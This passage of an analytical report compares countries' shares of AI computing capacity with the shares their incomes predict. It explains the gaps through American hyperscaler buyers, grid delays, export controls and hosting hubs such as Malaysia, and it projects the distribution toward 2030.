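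| Elasticity | United States | China | Other high-income countries | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 17% | 39% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 10% | 44% | 8% |
| 2 | 49% | 5% | 43% | 3% |
| 3 | 61% | 1% | 37% | 1% |
| 5 | 68% | under 0.1% | 32% | under 0.1% |

Earlier technologies suggest an elasticity of roughly 1.5 to 2, but only as a loose guide, so the table covers a wider range.

The choice of elasticity matters most for poor countries. At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100e. Kenya's predicted share is about 24,000 H100e at an elasticity of 1, 6,000 at 1.5 and 1,300 at 2. Raising the elasticity from 1 to 2 only doubles the American prediction.

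### No elasticity fits both the United States and China

Epoch AI's customs-based estimate gives the United States 72% of AI compute and China about 10%. An elasticity of 1.5 reproduces China's share. The elasticity that fits China ranges from about 1.8 if its true share is 7% to about 1.2 if it is 14%.

No elasticity reproduces the American share. The predicted share peaks at about 68%, at an elasticity of around 5, then falls because the United States is not the richest country per head. At very high elasticities, the formula shifts compute to Switzerland, Ireland, Norway and Singapore. At much lower elasticities than these, it already predicts almost no compute in China.

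Applying the formula to the average income of each of the four groups in the table, instead of to each country, can hide this result. The group averages give the United States 53% at an elasticity of 2 and 73% at 3, which looks like a good fit at 3. The country-by-country sum gives 61% at 3, because it counts the very rich countries in the other high-income group separately, and their incomes matter a lot at that elasticity.

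The ratio between the two countries is easier to match. The United States hosts 7.2 times as much compute as China, and an elasticity of about 1.85 gives a ratio of 7.1. At that elasticity, the formula predicts 46% for the United States and 6% for China, so each holds about 1.6 times its predicted share. The formula predicts 48% for all other countries together, but they hold only 18%. Its largest error is therefore overpredicting the share of the other rich countries, which have the income to hold far more compute than they do.

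### Income predicts older equipment better

The formula might be bad at predicting any kind of computing equipment. World Bank figures for June 2025 allow a check on three older kinds: capacity in co-location data centres, where an operator rents out space to many customers; the 500 leading supercomputers on the Top500 list; and secure internet servers, for which the figures are from 2024.

| Equipment | United States | China | Other high-income countries | Everyone else |
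|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-location data centre capacity | nearly 40% | 7% | about 38% | 16% |
| Supercomputer capacity | about 50% | 2% | about 47% | 1% |
| Secure internet servers | 50% | 1% | 41% | 7% |

Co-location capacity is close to the prediction for an elasticity of 1.5. The largest miss is for middle- and low-income countries, which have twice the predicted 8%. Supercomputers and servers are close to the prediction for an elasticity of 2, within four or five percentage points for every group. The American share of AI compute is 23 points above the prediction for 2 and 34 points above the prediction for 1.5.

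Income can therefore predict where much of the world's computing equipment is, but AI compute is an exception. But this comparison relies on co-location figures, which leave out the data centres that hyperscalers build for themselves. These contain much of the AI compute in the United States. Including them in the count of ordinary data centres would probably raise the American share and make the fit with income worse. The World Bank also thinks that the list understates China's supercomputers.

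### Which countries hold more or less than income predicts

A country's residual is the difference between what it holds and what income predicts. Dividing what it holds by the prediction gives a figure above 1 if it holds more than predicted and below 1 if it holds less. The table has only four rows because few countries have a published share of hosted AI compute. It uses an elasticity of 1.5, with predictions for elasticities of 1 and 2 in brackets.

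| Country or group | Predicted share | Share it hosts | Hosted ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38% (26%, 49%) | 72% | 1.9 |
| China | 10% (17%, 5%) | about 10%, range 7–14% | 1.0, range 0.7–1.4 |
| European Union | 20% (18%, 20%) | under 5% | under 0.25 |
| All other countries | 31% (40%, 26%) | at least 13% | at least 0.4 |

The EU's shortfall is the most reliable of these results, because its predicted share hardly depends on the elasticity. The figure of under 5% for its actual share is a Carnegie Endowment estimate for 2025, a year before the customs figures. Even if the EU's share had doubled since then, it would still be about half of the prediction. China's residual depends heavily on the elasticity, since China holds less compute than income predicts at an elasticity of 1 but about twice as much as predicted at 2.

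For individual countries outside these rows, a forecaster can at best compare a predicted quantity with partial evidence. The next table applies an elasticity of 1.5 to the 20 million H100e of late 2025.

| Country | Predicted share | Predicted H100e | Evidence on AI compute | Likely residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.3% | 1.1 million | Marginal share of known AI supercomputers | Below |
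| Britain | 4.0% | 800,000 | Marginal share of known AI supercomputers | Below |
| Japan | 3.1% | 620,000 | Marginal share of known AI supercomputers | Below |
| Italy | 2.2% | 440,000 | One large public machine, about 4,400 H100e | Far below |
| Australia | 2.2% | 440,000 | No major publicly known concentration of chips | Far below |
| South Korea | 1.8% | 360,000 | No major publicly known concentration of chips | Far below |
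| Malaysia | 0.3% | 53,000 | Large server imports, some of them re-exported | Unclear |

Private clusters could raise any of these countries' totals, but they would have to be enormous to close the gaps. Italy, for example, would need 100 times the capacity of its Leonardo supercomputer.

Germany falls short on AI compute but not on computing in general. It has 5.5% of the world's co-location data centres, close to the predicted 5.3%. It also has 41 of the 500 listed supercomputers, or 8%, and 10% of secure internet servers.

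Among poorer countries, Brazil has nine machines on the same list (1.8% of the total) and India has six (1.2%). Both shares are slightly above the predictions of 1.1% and 0.8%, but the machines are small, and the two countries together hold less capacity than income predicts. All low- and middle-income countries other than China together have under 5% of the listed machines and only 1% of the capacity, against a prediction of 8%, so counting machines understates their shortfall.

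For most other poor countries, the residual is close to meaningless. The prediction for Kenya, 6,000 H100e, is smaller than the error in any existing count, so a forecaster cannot tell whether Kenya has more or less compute than predicted.

### Raffel's plot of public clusters

One published comparison covers many more countries, but only part of their compute. Raffel (2026), in *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP*, listed about 80 GPU clusters that academics and other researchers can apply to use, then plotted each country's total capacity, in 16-bit operations per second, against its GDP.

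The plot shows some correlation, as expected, but Finland, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and the United States are "overachievers" well above the main line. In most cases, a single machine explains the result: LUMI in Finland, Alps in Switzerland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. The United States has several. Canada is right on the line. The pattern looks much the same when Raffel counts GPUs or their total memory. Raffel warns that the list may have gaps, though it mostly overlaps with Epoch AI's.

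Two of these countries, Italy and Germany, hold more public compute than their GDP predicts, but far less than it predicts when all AI compute is counted. The results differ because public clusters reflect government spending on research machines, which are a tiny part of the world's AI compute.

Raffel estimates that a government programme worth 980 million Canadian dollars could buy about 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, enough to lift Canada from the line to the overachievers. Those chips would equal roughly 25,000 H100e, or about 0.1% of the world total at the end of 2025. Canada's predicted share at an elasticity of 1.5 is 2.3%, almost 20 times as much.

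The plot also differs from the share formula because it compares total compute with total GDP, so a large poor country and a small rich one with the same GDP are in the same place on the horizontal axis. India and Britain have almost the same GDP, but Britain's income per head is 22 times India's, so at an elasticity of 1.5 the formula gives Britain five times India's share.

### Too few countries to estimate an elasticity

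With so few published shares, almost any elasticity can look well supported. Using compute per head and income per head, a forecaster can calculate the elasticity implied by any pair of countries or groups:

implied elasticity = ln(ratio of compute per head) ÷ ln(ratio of income per head)

The United States has about 30 times China's compute per head and 6.2 times its income, which implies an income elasticity of 1.9. It has about 75 times the rest of the world's compute per head and 8.3 times its income, which implies 2.0. China has two and a half times the rest of the world's compute per head but only about a third more income, which implies about 3.2. These estimates are not independent, because they come from the same data. The third is especially fragile because China's income is so close to the rest of the world's average that a small change in either would move the result a lot.

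A line through two points always fits perfectly, so a forecaster with only the American and Chinese figures could not tell that the other countries are far from it. Better data for 20 or 30 countries would improve the forecast more than a better formula.

### The effect of the United States on the other residuals

World shares have to add up to 100%, so the American surplus lowers the share left for everyone else. China seems to match its prediction exactly in the world table, but it holds 10 of the 28 percentage points outside the United States, or 36% of that compute. This is more than twice the 16% predicted at an elasticity of 1.5, and it is still above the 23% predicted at an elasticity of 1.

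The EU's share also rises when the United States is excluded, from 5% to at most 18%, but the prediction for it is 33%. The judgement that Europe lags therefore doesn't depend on including the United States in the comparison. The judgement that China holds about as much compute as its income predicts does depend on it.

Fitting a line to total holdings instead of their logarithms makes the problem worse. The United States holds so much more than any other country that the line has to pass close to it, so the other countries' residuals partly reflect the American data. Using logarithms avoids this, but gives the estimate for a very small country as much weight as the one for China.

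### Imports, plans and stocks

The historical series count equipment in use, but much of the evidence on AI chips records purchases or plans. This difference is small for the customs-based shares. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Even at the slower pace of 2.5-fold a year, chips bought before 2022 would be only a few percent of the total, so compute acquired since then approximates the stock well.

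A shorter period can give a different answer. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from Epoch AI's data that the United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the compute added in that half-year would make up about 37% of the stock at the end of it. If the United States then held 72% of the stock, it held about 68% at the start of the year, so it was moving further from its predicted share. The same article gives China 18% of the world's AI chips by number but 10% by computing power, so a forecaster who counted chips would wrongly conclude that China held almost twice its predicted share.

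Raw trade data are much less reliable. According to OEC, Hong Kong took 20.2% of the world's processor-chip imports in 2023 and the United States took 4.9%, yet Hong Kong's predicted share of AI compute is 0.4%. Hong Kong re-exports most of the chips it imports, and American data centres mainly receive theirs already installed in servers. Malaysia's import figures can also mislead, because its apparent unrecorded re-exports to China, perhaps 180,000 H100e, are more than three times its predicted holdings.

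Lists of data centres can mix existing sites with planned ones. Voronoi, a website for charts, lists 496 major clusters in ten countries as operating, with a combined 79 million H100e. That is about twice the roughly 40 million H100e sold worldwide by September 2026, so the total probably includes sites that companies have only announced. Including plans would also make China's share too low, because too little is known about Chinese projects. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of clusters planned to 2030 for that reason.

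Lists of only the largest sites have a different bias. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) covers more than 60 sites that Epoch AI identified as operating or under construction in July 2026, which together have about 12 million H100e. Only three of the sites, about 5%, are in China. That is half of China's share of all compute, which suggests that more of its compute is in smaller sites or ones that analysts have not found.

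### Owned compute and misleading GDP figures

Counting owned instead of hosted compute changes the elasticity that seems to fit China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That share matches an elasticity of 2, whereas China's hosted share matches 1.5. Including smuggled chips raises the owned share to about 9% and lowers the matching elasticity to about 1.6. American companies own at least 74%, and the United States is above every prediction whether we count owned or hosted compute.

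In smaller countries, the residuals for hosted and owned compute can have opposite signs. Suppose an American hyperscaler installs 100,000 H100e in a country where income predicts 50,000, and local firms own none. The country then hosts twice as much compute as predicted, while its firms own less than predicted. A forecaster who compared a hosted count from one source with a GDP-based prediction of owned compute from another would not be measuring either residual.

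GDP can mislead too, even though it is the best-measured number in the formula. Foreign multinationals inflate Ireland's GDP by recording profits there for tax reasons. In 2015 it was 43% higher than a measure that the Central Bank of Ireland created to remove such distortions. Overstating total GDP also overstates GDP per head, so the formula counts the error more than once. A 43% overstatement raises Ireland's predicted compute by about 71% at an elasticity of 1.5, and roughly doubles it at an elasticity of 2. If Ireland has less compute than the formula predicts, the shortfall would therefore be partly an accounting effect. The same is true to a lesser degree of Luxembourg and Singapore.

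## Explaining the countries that hold more or less than income predicts

At an income elasticity of 1.5, the United States hosts 1.9 times its predicted share of AI compute, and the European Union hosts less than a quarter of its predicted share. The United States has more than predicted mainly because most of the companies that buy AI chips in bulk are American and install most of their chips at home. Europe has no buyers of that size, and its projects wait longer for electricity. China does have large buyers, but export controls keep the best chips from them. Malaysia hosts compute for customers in other countries. Most poor countries would need too little compute, at their incomes, to fill a data centre.

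Several explanations could produce the same miss, so a forecaster needs evidence that would fit one and contradict the others.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Home country of the big buyers, and their capital | Compute collects where the buyers have their headquarters, even if other sites are as quick and cheap |
| Time to power (how soon a site gets permits and electricity) | Holdings follow the speed of building, whoever owns the chips, and local rental prices are high where building is slow |
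| Renting from abroad | Countries with few chips import a lot of computing services and pay normal prices for them |
| Export controls | Only restricted countries fall short, and mostly in the best chips |
| Early phase of a new technology | The leader's share falls as others start, and other countries arrive roughly in order of income |

### Most of the large buyers are American

The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, or 2% of American GDP, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. These companies therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the spending, close to the 72% of AI compute that the United States hosts and far above its 26% share of world GDP.

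That match is partly circular, because the spending buys the compute. Pilz and colleagues trace the spending to an earlier lead in cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the world cloud market in 2019, so they already had customers, sites and cash when demand for AI rose sharply. American companies also helped develop 338 of 476 notable AI models and trained 18 of the 25 largest.

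The share formula assumes that a country pays for its equipment out of its own income. This was reasonable for telephones, but cloud companies buy chips with revenue from all over the world. When a German firm pays Microsoft for software, it helps pay for chips in Wisconsin, so the formula predicts compute in Germany that is actually in the United States.

Cheap capital adds to the advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the real cost of capital for the largest technology companies at around 6% a year. At that rate, a company that spreads the price of a chip over four years pays 29% of the price each year. At 12%, it would pay 33%, which is 14% more for a chip bought from Nvidia at the same price.

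None of this requires American companies to build in America, but most of the big buyers' chips are there. Customs records indicate that the United States hosts 72% of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's ownership figures, six American companies own at least 74%, and Chinese companies own about 5%, nearly all of it outside the United States. Even if the owners of the remaining 21% kept every chip in the United States, the six companies would have to supply 51 of the country's 72 percentage points. That means at least two-thirds of their chips are there, although the calculation combines ownership at the end of 2025 with customs data up to October 2026.

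Investment abroad is also small by comparison. North American companies announced $426 billion of foreign data centres between 2016 and September 2025, according to *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), published by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment. The total is less than the biggest American companies will spend in 2026 alone, though the two figures may not count chips in the same way. Of that total, $199 billion was for Western Europe, $133 billion for East Asia and the Pacific, and $13 billion for Africa.

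Scarce chips may also go to American buyers first. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) report that the United States and China drove growth in imports of servers, graphics cards and their parts in 2024. The European Union's imports have grown only slightly for several years. In the second quarter of 2025, Taiwan's exports of these goods to the United States kept growing while those to the rest of the world fell. Suppliers may have diverted shipments to American customers, or demand elsewhere may simply have been weaker.

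### What a delay costs

Speed is one reason to build at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model for the Carnegie Endowment to calculate what the same data centre would be worth in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Britain and the United States. They assume a 100-megawatt data centre, which is large but too small to train a frontier model. The owner replaces its Nvidia GB200 chips every four years, initially charges $10 an hour for each chip and keeps the chips busy 70% of the time.

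The inputs are the costs of equipment, construction, electricity and staff, the taxes in each country, and the months until the site opens. The model then adds up the cash the site earns over twelve years, counting later money for less:

value = sum over all years of (cash flow in year *t* ÷ 1.06^*t*) + final value ÷ 1.06^*n*

Here *n* is the number of years left in the twelve-year period, and the final value is eight times the site's average yearly operating profit. Each country's result is the average of two cases. In the first, the owner runs gas turbines or engines on site until the grid connection arrives. In the second, the site stays closed until then.

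An American site is worth roughly $10 billion in the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then change one input at a time.

| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

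The UAE builds fastest, taking about 22 months from approval to the first running chips. The United States takes 24 months, Britain 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42, and most other countries take two to three years. The UAE also has the most valuable site, worth 3.5% more than the American one, and Germany has the least valuable. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop from second place to fifth in site value, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A long war with Iran would make the UAE's site worth 7.8% less than the American one.

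The cost of delay comes mostly from the 6% discount rate. Delaying every cash flow by a year divides the value by 1.06, which reduces it by 5.7%, or about $570 million. The model's figure is $543 million. At a 12% rate, a year's delay would reduce the value by almost 11%. The calculation leaves out the harm to a developer if rivals train better models in the meantime, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider important.

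The conclusion that speed matters more than energy prices or tax is right for the United States but less clear for Europe, because industrial electricity in much of Europe costs two to three times the American price. In the model, tripling the electricity price would cost about $880 million, as much as an 18-month delay. Revenue could matter even more, since a 5% rise increases a site's value by about 8.5%. The model assumes the same revenue in every country, so it can't be used to judge whether a site near important customers would earn enough to make up for a late start.

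The data on building times also vary in quality. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues used 20 sites tracked by Epoch AI. Sites with their own power took 13 months on average and those on the grid took 25, which they raised to 18 and 30 in the model to be cautious. The Indian figure for grid power is based mostly on two projects by one company. The ranking of countries is more reliable than the estimated gaps between them.

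Fast building in America depends heavily on those on-site turbines. Connecting a new power source to the American grid took five years on average in 2023, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Texas takes two to three years because it connects projects before it finishes upgrading the lines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without on-site power, American building times would be closer to Germany's.

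Speed cannot fully explain the American surplus, however. Canada, Finland and India score almost as high as the United States in the model, so if speed were enough, they would probably host more compute than their incomes predict. No published count suggests that they do. The chips are in America rather than the other fast countries because the big buyers are American, and speed has given those buyers little reason to go elsewhere.

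### Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea

Cloud companies already rent out AI chips in all four countries, but not in large numbers. American rules do not stop any of the four countries from buying more.

A delay reduces a country's share by much more than it reduces a data centre's value, because the world's compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose Germany wanted as much compute as the United States in proportion to its predicted share, and started at the same time, but each project took 18 months longer. Germany would always have what it should have had 18 months earlier:

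1 ÷ 2.5^1.5 = 0.25

So the German delay alone could reduce holdings to a quarter. A delay of ten months, the gap between Britain and the United States, would reduce them to a little under half.

The EU's actual gap with the United States is wider. The EU hosts at most 0.25 times its predicted share and the United States 1.9 times, a ratio of at least 7.6. If the wait for power were as long in every EU country as in Germany, it would account for a factor of 4 and leave a factor of 1.9 to explain. If it were as short everywhere as in Britain, it would account for a factor of only 2.1 and leave 3.5. Most of the countries in the Carnegie model are closer to Britain than to Germany, so for Europe as a whole the missing buyers probably matter at least as much as the wait for power.

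Britain, Germany and Japan used to do well in supercomputing because their governments paid for the machines. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year from 2019, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of eight. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth as much as the first Colossus. A country whose computing depended on science budgets therefore fell behind even if its government kept buying.

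Telephones have a similar history. In 1914 the United States had 65% of the world's telephones, and private companies ran its networks. In much of Europe, state post offices ran the telephone service or restricted the companies that did, partly to protect their telegram revenue. With an elasticity of 1.5 and Angus Maddison's estimates of regional incomes in 1913, the share formula predicts that Western Europe would have 39% of the world's telephones. It actually had less than 35%, the combined share of all countries outside the United States.

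Renting from abroad could make up for the missing chips. If it did so fully, renting a chip would cost about the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found roughly this in January 2026. Google's and Amazon's prices for chips of the H100's generation were within a 10% band in most of the ten countries, which suggests customers in Germany or Britain are not desperate for local chips.

South Korea is the exception, with prices 23% higher. It also has some of the longest building times, and power companies there have delayed more than half of recent grid upgrades. We would expect both high prices and slow building if a lack of power, rather than a lack of demand, limits supply. The wait for power is therefore a stronger explanation for South Korea than for any other country in this group.

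The trade figures give less support to the idea that Europe simply rents its compute. The Carnegie site earns about $2.4 billion a year when full. At that rate, American cloud exports of $8.3 billion in 2023 would pay for about 350 megawatts, or roughly 400,000 H100e. The EU's shortfall at the end of 2025 was at least 3 million H100e. The export figures are old and leave out subscriptions to services such as ChatGPT, so the amount of rented compute must be larger. But renting would have had to grow enormously in two years to close the gap.

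The Carnegie model does not cover Japan, so there is no comparable estimate of how long a site there waits for power. Capital does not seem to be the obstacle. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is a main partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, which began in Texas, so Japanese money is paying for compute that is recorded as American in customs data. The best supported explanation for Japan is that it has no global cloud company of its own.

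### China

China hosts about as much AI compute as an elasticity of 1.5 predicts, but more than twice its predicted share when the United States is left out of the comparison. Relative to prediction, it does far better than Germany or Japan, although it is poorer and cannot freely buy the best chips.

The main difference is that China has large buyers of its own. Aykut and colleagues note that foreign companies invest little in Chinese data centres because domestic companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and state-owned operators such as China Telecom finance most of them. The government's Eastern Data, Western Computing programme moves energy-intensive work to western provinces, where power is cheaper. The two countries with big cloud companies also have the most compute, which is good evidence for the home-country explanation.

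Electricity does not limit China's AI compute. Its power generation rose from a third of the American level in 2000 to almost two and a half times that level in 2024, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has enough power and land for every chip it could plausibly make.

Export controls affect the quality of China's chips. Based on the chip counts that 何 reports, the average chip in China does a little over half as much as the world average. With the same number of average chips, China would hold 18% of the world's compute, or 1.8 times its predicted share. The United States holds 1.9 times its predicted share. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Chinese companies might buy fewer chips if each one did more, or more chips if no licence were required.

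China's imports of servers and graphics cards also fell in the second quarter of 2025, when the United States tightened its restrictions. De Soyres and colleagues point out that companies had rushed to import before then, so the controls explain only part of the fall. Still, the most likely explanation for China's apparent fit with its income is that large domestic buyers raise its holdings and export controls lower them by a similar amount. The fit is therefore weak evidence for the income formula, and a change in the controls could end it.

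The Soviet Union is the closest historical case. Western governments restricted computer sales to it for four decades, and Soviet engineers copied IBM machines that were already several years old. But the Soviet economy had no commercial computer buyers comparable to Alibaba, so we cannot tell how much of its lag in computers the restrictions caused.

### Malaysia, Ireland and the Nordic countries

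Some small countries attract more data centres than their own customers need. Malaysia is the clearest case in Asia. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of land and power, and the Malaysian state of Johor is just across the strait. In a 2024 report on access to compute, the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, linked 210 megawatts of new Malaysian capacity to demand from Singapore.

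Aykut and colleagues name Malaysia, India and Brazil as the main destinations in emerging markets for foreign investment in data centres. A Malaysian government office helps investors get permits quickly. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have announced projects in Malaysia, as has Nvidia with the Malaysian company YTL Power, worth about $14.7 billion in total. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100e, that would buy about 460,000 H100e, more than four times Malaysia's predicted share of the world's current stock. But Amazon's spending runs to 2038, and much of the total will pay for ordinary cloud computing.

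Malaysia's apparent surplus has two other possible sources. Some of the servers it imported probably went on to China, as Juniewicz found in the trade data. Chinese companies also rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy at home, and those chips stay in the country. Export controls may therefore lower China's holdings and raise Malaysia's. The licensing rules that the United States introduced in November 2026 will help test whether the surplus depends on China, because a hub that mainly served Singapore should keep growing under them.

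Ireland became a base for American cloud companies before the AI boom, helped by low corporate tax and access to the EU market. By 2023 its data centres were using about a fifth of the country's electricity, and the grid operator had restricted new connections around Dublin. The Tony Blair Institute reported that operators in Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland were replacing old servers with a smaller number suited to AI, because they lacked space and power. Ireland may therefore be a hub for older kinds of computing but not for AI, though nobody has published a count of its AI chips. Its history suggests that low tax cannot make up for a shortage of grid capacity.

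How quickly a data centre can get power explains the appeal of Finland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark better than the cold weather that is often cited. In the Carnegie model, building in a hot climate rather than a cool one like Finland's adds only $60 million to a site's costs, about as much as a delay of a month or two. Finland's main advantages are quick permits and a power system with spare capacity from wind farms, although some of its transmission lines are overloaded.

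Cheap electricity also matters less than the history of aluminium suggests. Electricity is about a third of the cost of making aluminium, which is why Iceland could become a large exporter. In the Carnegie model, electricity comes to less than 5% of a data centre's revenue. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing services across 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute differs between them by only 12 to 20%, because hardware dominates the cost and sells at world prices. Small extra costs from regulation, finance or a lack of trust can cancel the benefit of cheap power.

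AI companies need a great deal of electricity in one place, and they care more about how soon they can get it than about its price. A country with a large unused supply can therefore become a hub, but cheap power alone is probably not enough. India and Brazil may exceed their predicted shares if companies carry out their plans, such as Microsoft's to invest $17.5 billion in India by 2029. Those plans are weak evidence of how many chips either country has now.

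### Countries with almost no compute

Most poor countries have almost no AI compute, but their incomes predict that they would have very little. Kenya's predicted holding at the end of 2025, about 6,000 H100e, would need only five megawatts of power if the chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2. The site in the Carnegie model is twenty times that size.

Land, grid connections and cooling cost less per chip on a large site, as Aykut and colleagues explain. A company therefore has good reason to build one large data centre for a whole region and serve the neighbouring countries over the internet. The host then has many times its predicted share and its neighbours have none, even if they all have similar incomes, a pattern that a smooth formula like the one for shares cannot predict.

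A large data center can also be too big for a small country's grid. One the size of Colossus 2 would use as much power as about half of Kenya's peak electricity demand. Many countries were too small for a standard nuclear reactor for the same reason. Engineers generally avoid putting a reactor on a grid if it would supply more than about a tenth of the power, because the grid would fail when the reactor stopped.

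Aykut and colleagues list what draws data centres to poorer countries: reliable electricity, good fibre and international cables, land and permits, finance, predictable rules on data, and large customers nearby. They found that power cuts in South Africa and weak transmission lines in Viet Nam put investors off. Lokshin puts more weight on whether foreign customers trust a country's laws and contracts than on its power supply. Both views can be right, since a large site needs electricity to run at all, and foreign customers must trust the country before they will send work there.

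Renting from abroad explains less than it may seem to about why low-income countries hold so little compute. These countries buy almost no American cloud services, and their people use ChatGPT far less than people in rich countries do. Low income limits how much compute people there use, and the advantages of large sites determine which country hosts it.

Foreign companies invest in Africa, but less than they do elsewhere. Africa received about $33 billion of the roughly $800 billion in foreign data-centre investment announced between 2016 and September 2025. Western Europe received about ten times as much. African companies announced $8 billion of projects outside their home countries, all within Africa.

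### Could it simply be too early?

All of these gaps might shrink with time. New technologies usually start in a few countries, so in the first fifteen years of any of them, some countries would hold far more than income predicts and others far less.

In 1913 the United States had 65% of the world's telephones, more than its income predicted. With Maddison's estimates for that year, the share formula gives about 28% at an elasticity of 1.5 and 37% at 2, so the actual share was 2.3 and 1.8 times the predicted shares. For AI compute, the ratios are 1.9 and 1.5. By 1990 the American share of telephone lines was roughly equal to the American share of world GDP. A surplus as large as today's has disappeared before, although it took most of a century.

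So far, AI compute is becoming more concentrated rather than spreading out. The American share is higher for new compute than for the existing stock, and Epoch AI found that the five American hyperscalers' share of the total was still rising at the end of 2025.

A few years of rising concentration do not rule out a later fall. Cars first appeared in Germany in the 1880s, but by the late 1920s Americans owned roughly four-fifths of the world's cars. Their share is now about a fifth.

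Europeans who wanted to drive needed cars in Europe, so rising European incomes were bound to bring more cars there. A European who wants to use AI can rely on chips in Texas for most purposes, and higher incomes in Europe may pay for still more chips in Texas. Also, if the gaps between countries existed only because AI is new, other countries would be acquiring compute roughly in order of income. Yet China has more compute than Germany and Japan, which have higher incomes, and Malaysia has attracted large sites while Italy and Australia have no publicly known major ones.

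The early phase therefore explains little about which countries are ahead or behind today, though it could explain part of the American surplus. If so, the first sign would be that the American share of newly added compute stays below the American share of existing compute for several years.

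## Projecting the distribution to 2030

How far countries can close their gaps by 2030 depends heavily on how fast the world's stock of AI compute grows, because faster growth makes a late start more costly. Suppose two countries of equal size and wealth follow the same path, but one of them is *D* years behind. If the leader's stock grows *g*-fold a year, then:

follower's holdings ÷ leader's holdings = *g*^(−*D*)

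A delay of a few years mattered little with railways. The world's track grew about 4% a year, from roughly 210,000 kilometres in 1870 to 1.1 million in 1913. At that rate, a country five years behind the leader would still have had 82% as much track. If AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a country five years behind has 1% as much as the leader.

| Technology | Growth | 1 year behind | 2 years behind | 5 years behind |
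|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1870–1913 | 4% a year | 96% | 92% | 82% |
| Railways, 1840–1860 | 14% a year | 88% | 77% | 52% |
| AI compute | 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 1% |
| AI compute | 3-fold a year | 33% | 11% | 0.4% |

The formula also works in reverse, turning a gap in holdings into a delay:

*D* = ln(leader's holdings ÷ follower's holdings) ÷ ln(*g*)

The United States hosts about 30 times as much compute per person as China. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that puts China ln(30) ÷ ln(2.5), or 3.7 years, behind. The rest of the world, with a 75-fold gap, is 4.7 years behind. The true lags are probably a little shorter, because compute grew faster in 2023. By comparison, Uruguay's electricity use was 41 years behind America's.

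At the same growth rate, the chips in place at the end of 2026 will be under 3% of the stock four years later, so the American share in 2030 will depend almost entirely on who buys chips between now and then. Catching up would still be hard, because China has about a seventh of the American total and its stock would need to grow 3.7-fold a year to draw level in five years if the American stock grew 2.5-fold a year.

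### How fast the stock is growing

The 2.5-fold rate is the growth since 2024 in the computing power of chips sold each quarter, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The delay formula requires the growth rate of the whole stock, which has been slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while new installations grew 2.7-fold.

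The stock can grow faster than sales for a while after sales growth slows. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13 million of those were new. If sales then grew 2.5-fold, they would add 33 million in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2027, the stock would grow 2.6-fold. Using a growth factor of 2.5 therefore slightly understates the current effect of a delay.

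The older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1) is too high for a forecast because Epoch AI fitted it to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, which include the surge of 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also gives 3.3. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

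Even 2.5-fold annual growth would be hard to sustain until 2030. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so spending would have to grow 68% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68) to keep pace. Annual spending would rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $8 trillion in 2030, some 6% of today's world GDP. Epoch AI concludes that growth at such rates could last only if AI greatly sped up the economy.

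A slowdown in compute growth would help countries that are behind by a fixed number of years. One published forecast has the power capacity of the world's AI data centres growing only 1.25-fold a year by 2031. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in each of the last two years while its computing power roughly quadrupled, a gain of about a third per watt. If chips kept improving at that rate, compute would grow about 1.67-fold a year (1.25 × 1.33), and a country two years behind would have 36% of the leader's holdings instead of 16%.

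That benefit depends on why the country is behind. A German site that opens 18 months late because of the grid would lose less ground if growth were slower. But if Germany holds little compute because the big buyers prefer to build in America, slower growth would not change the ratio of German to American compute.

### Published projections

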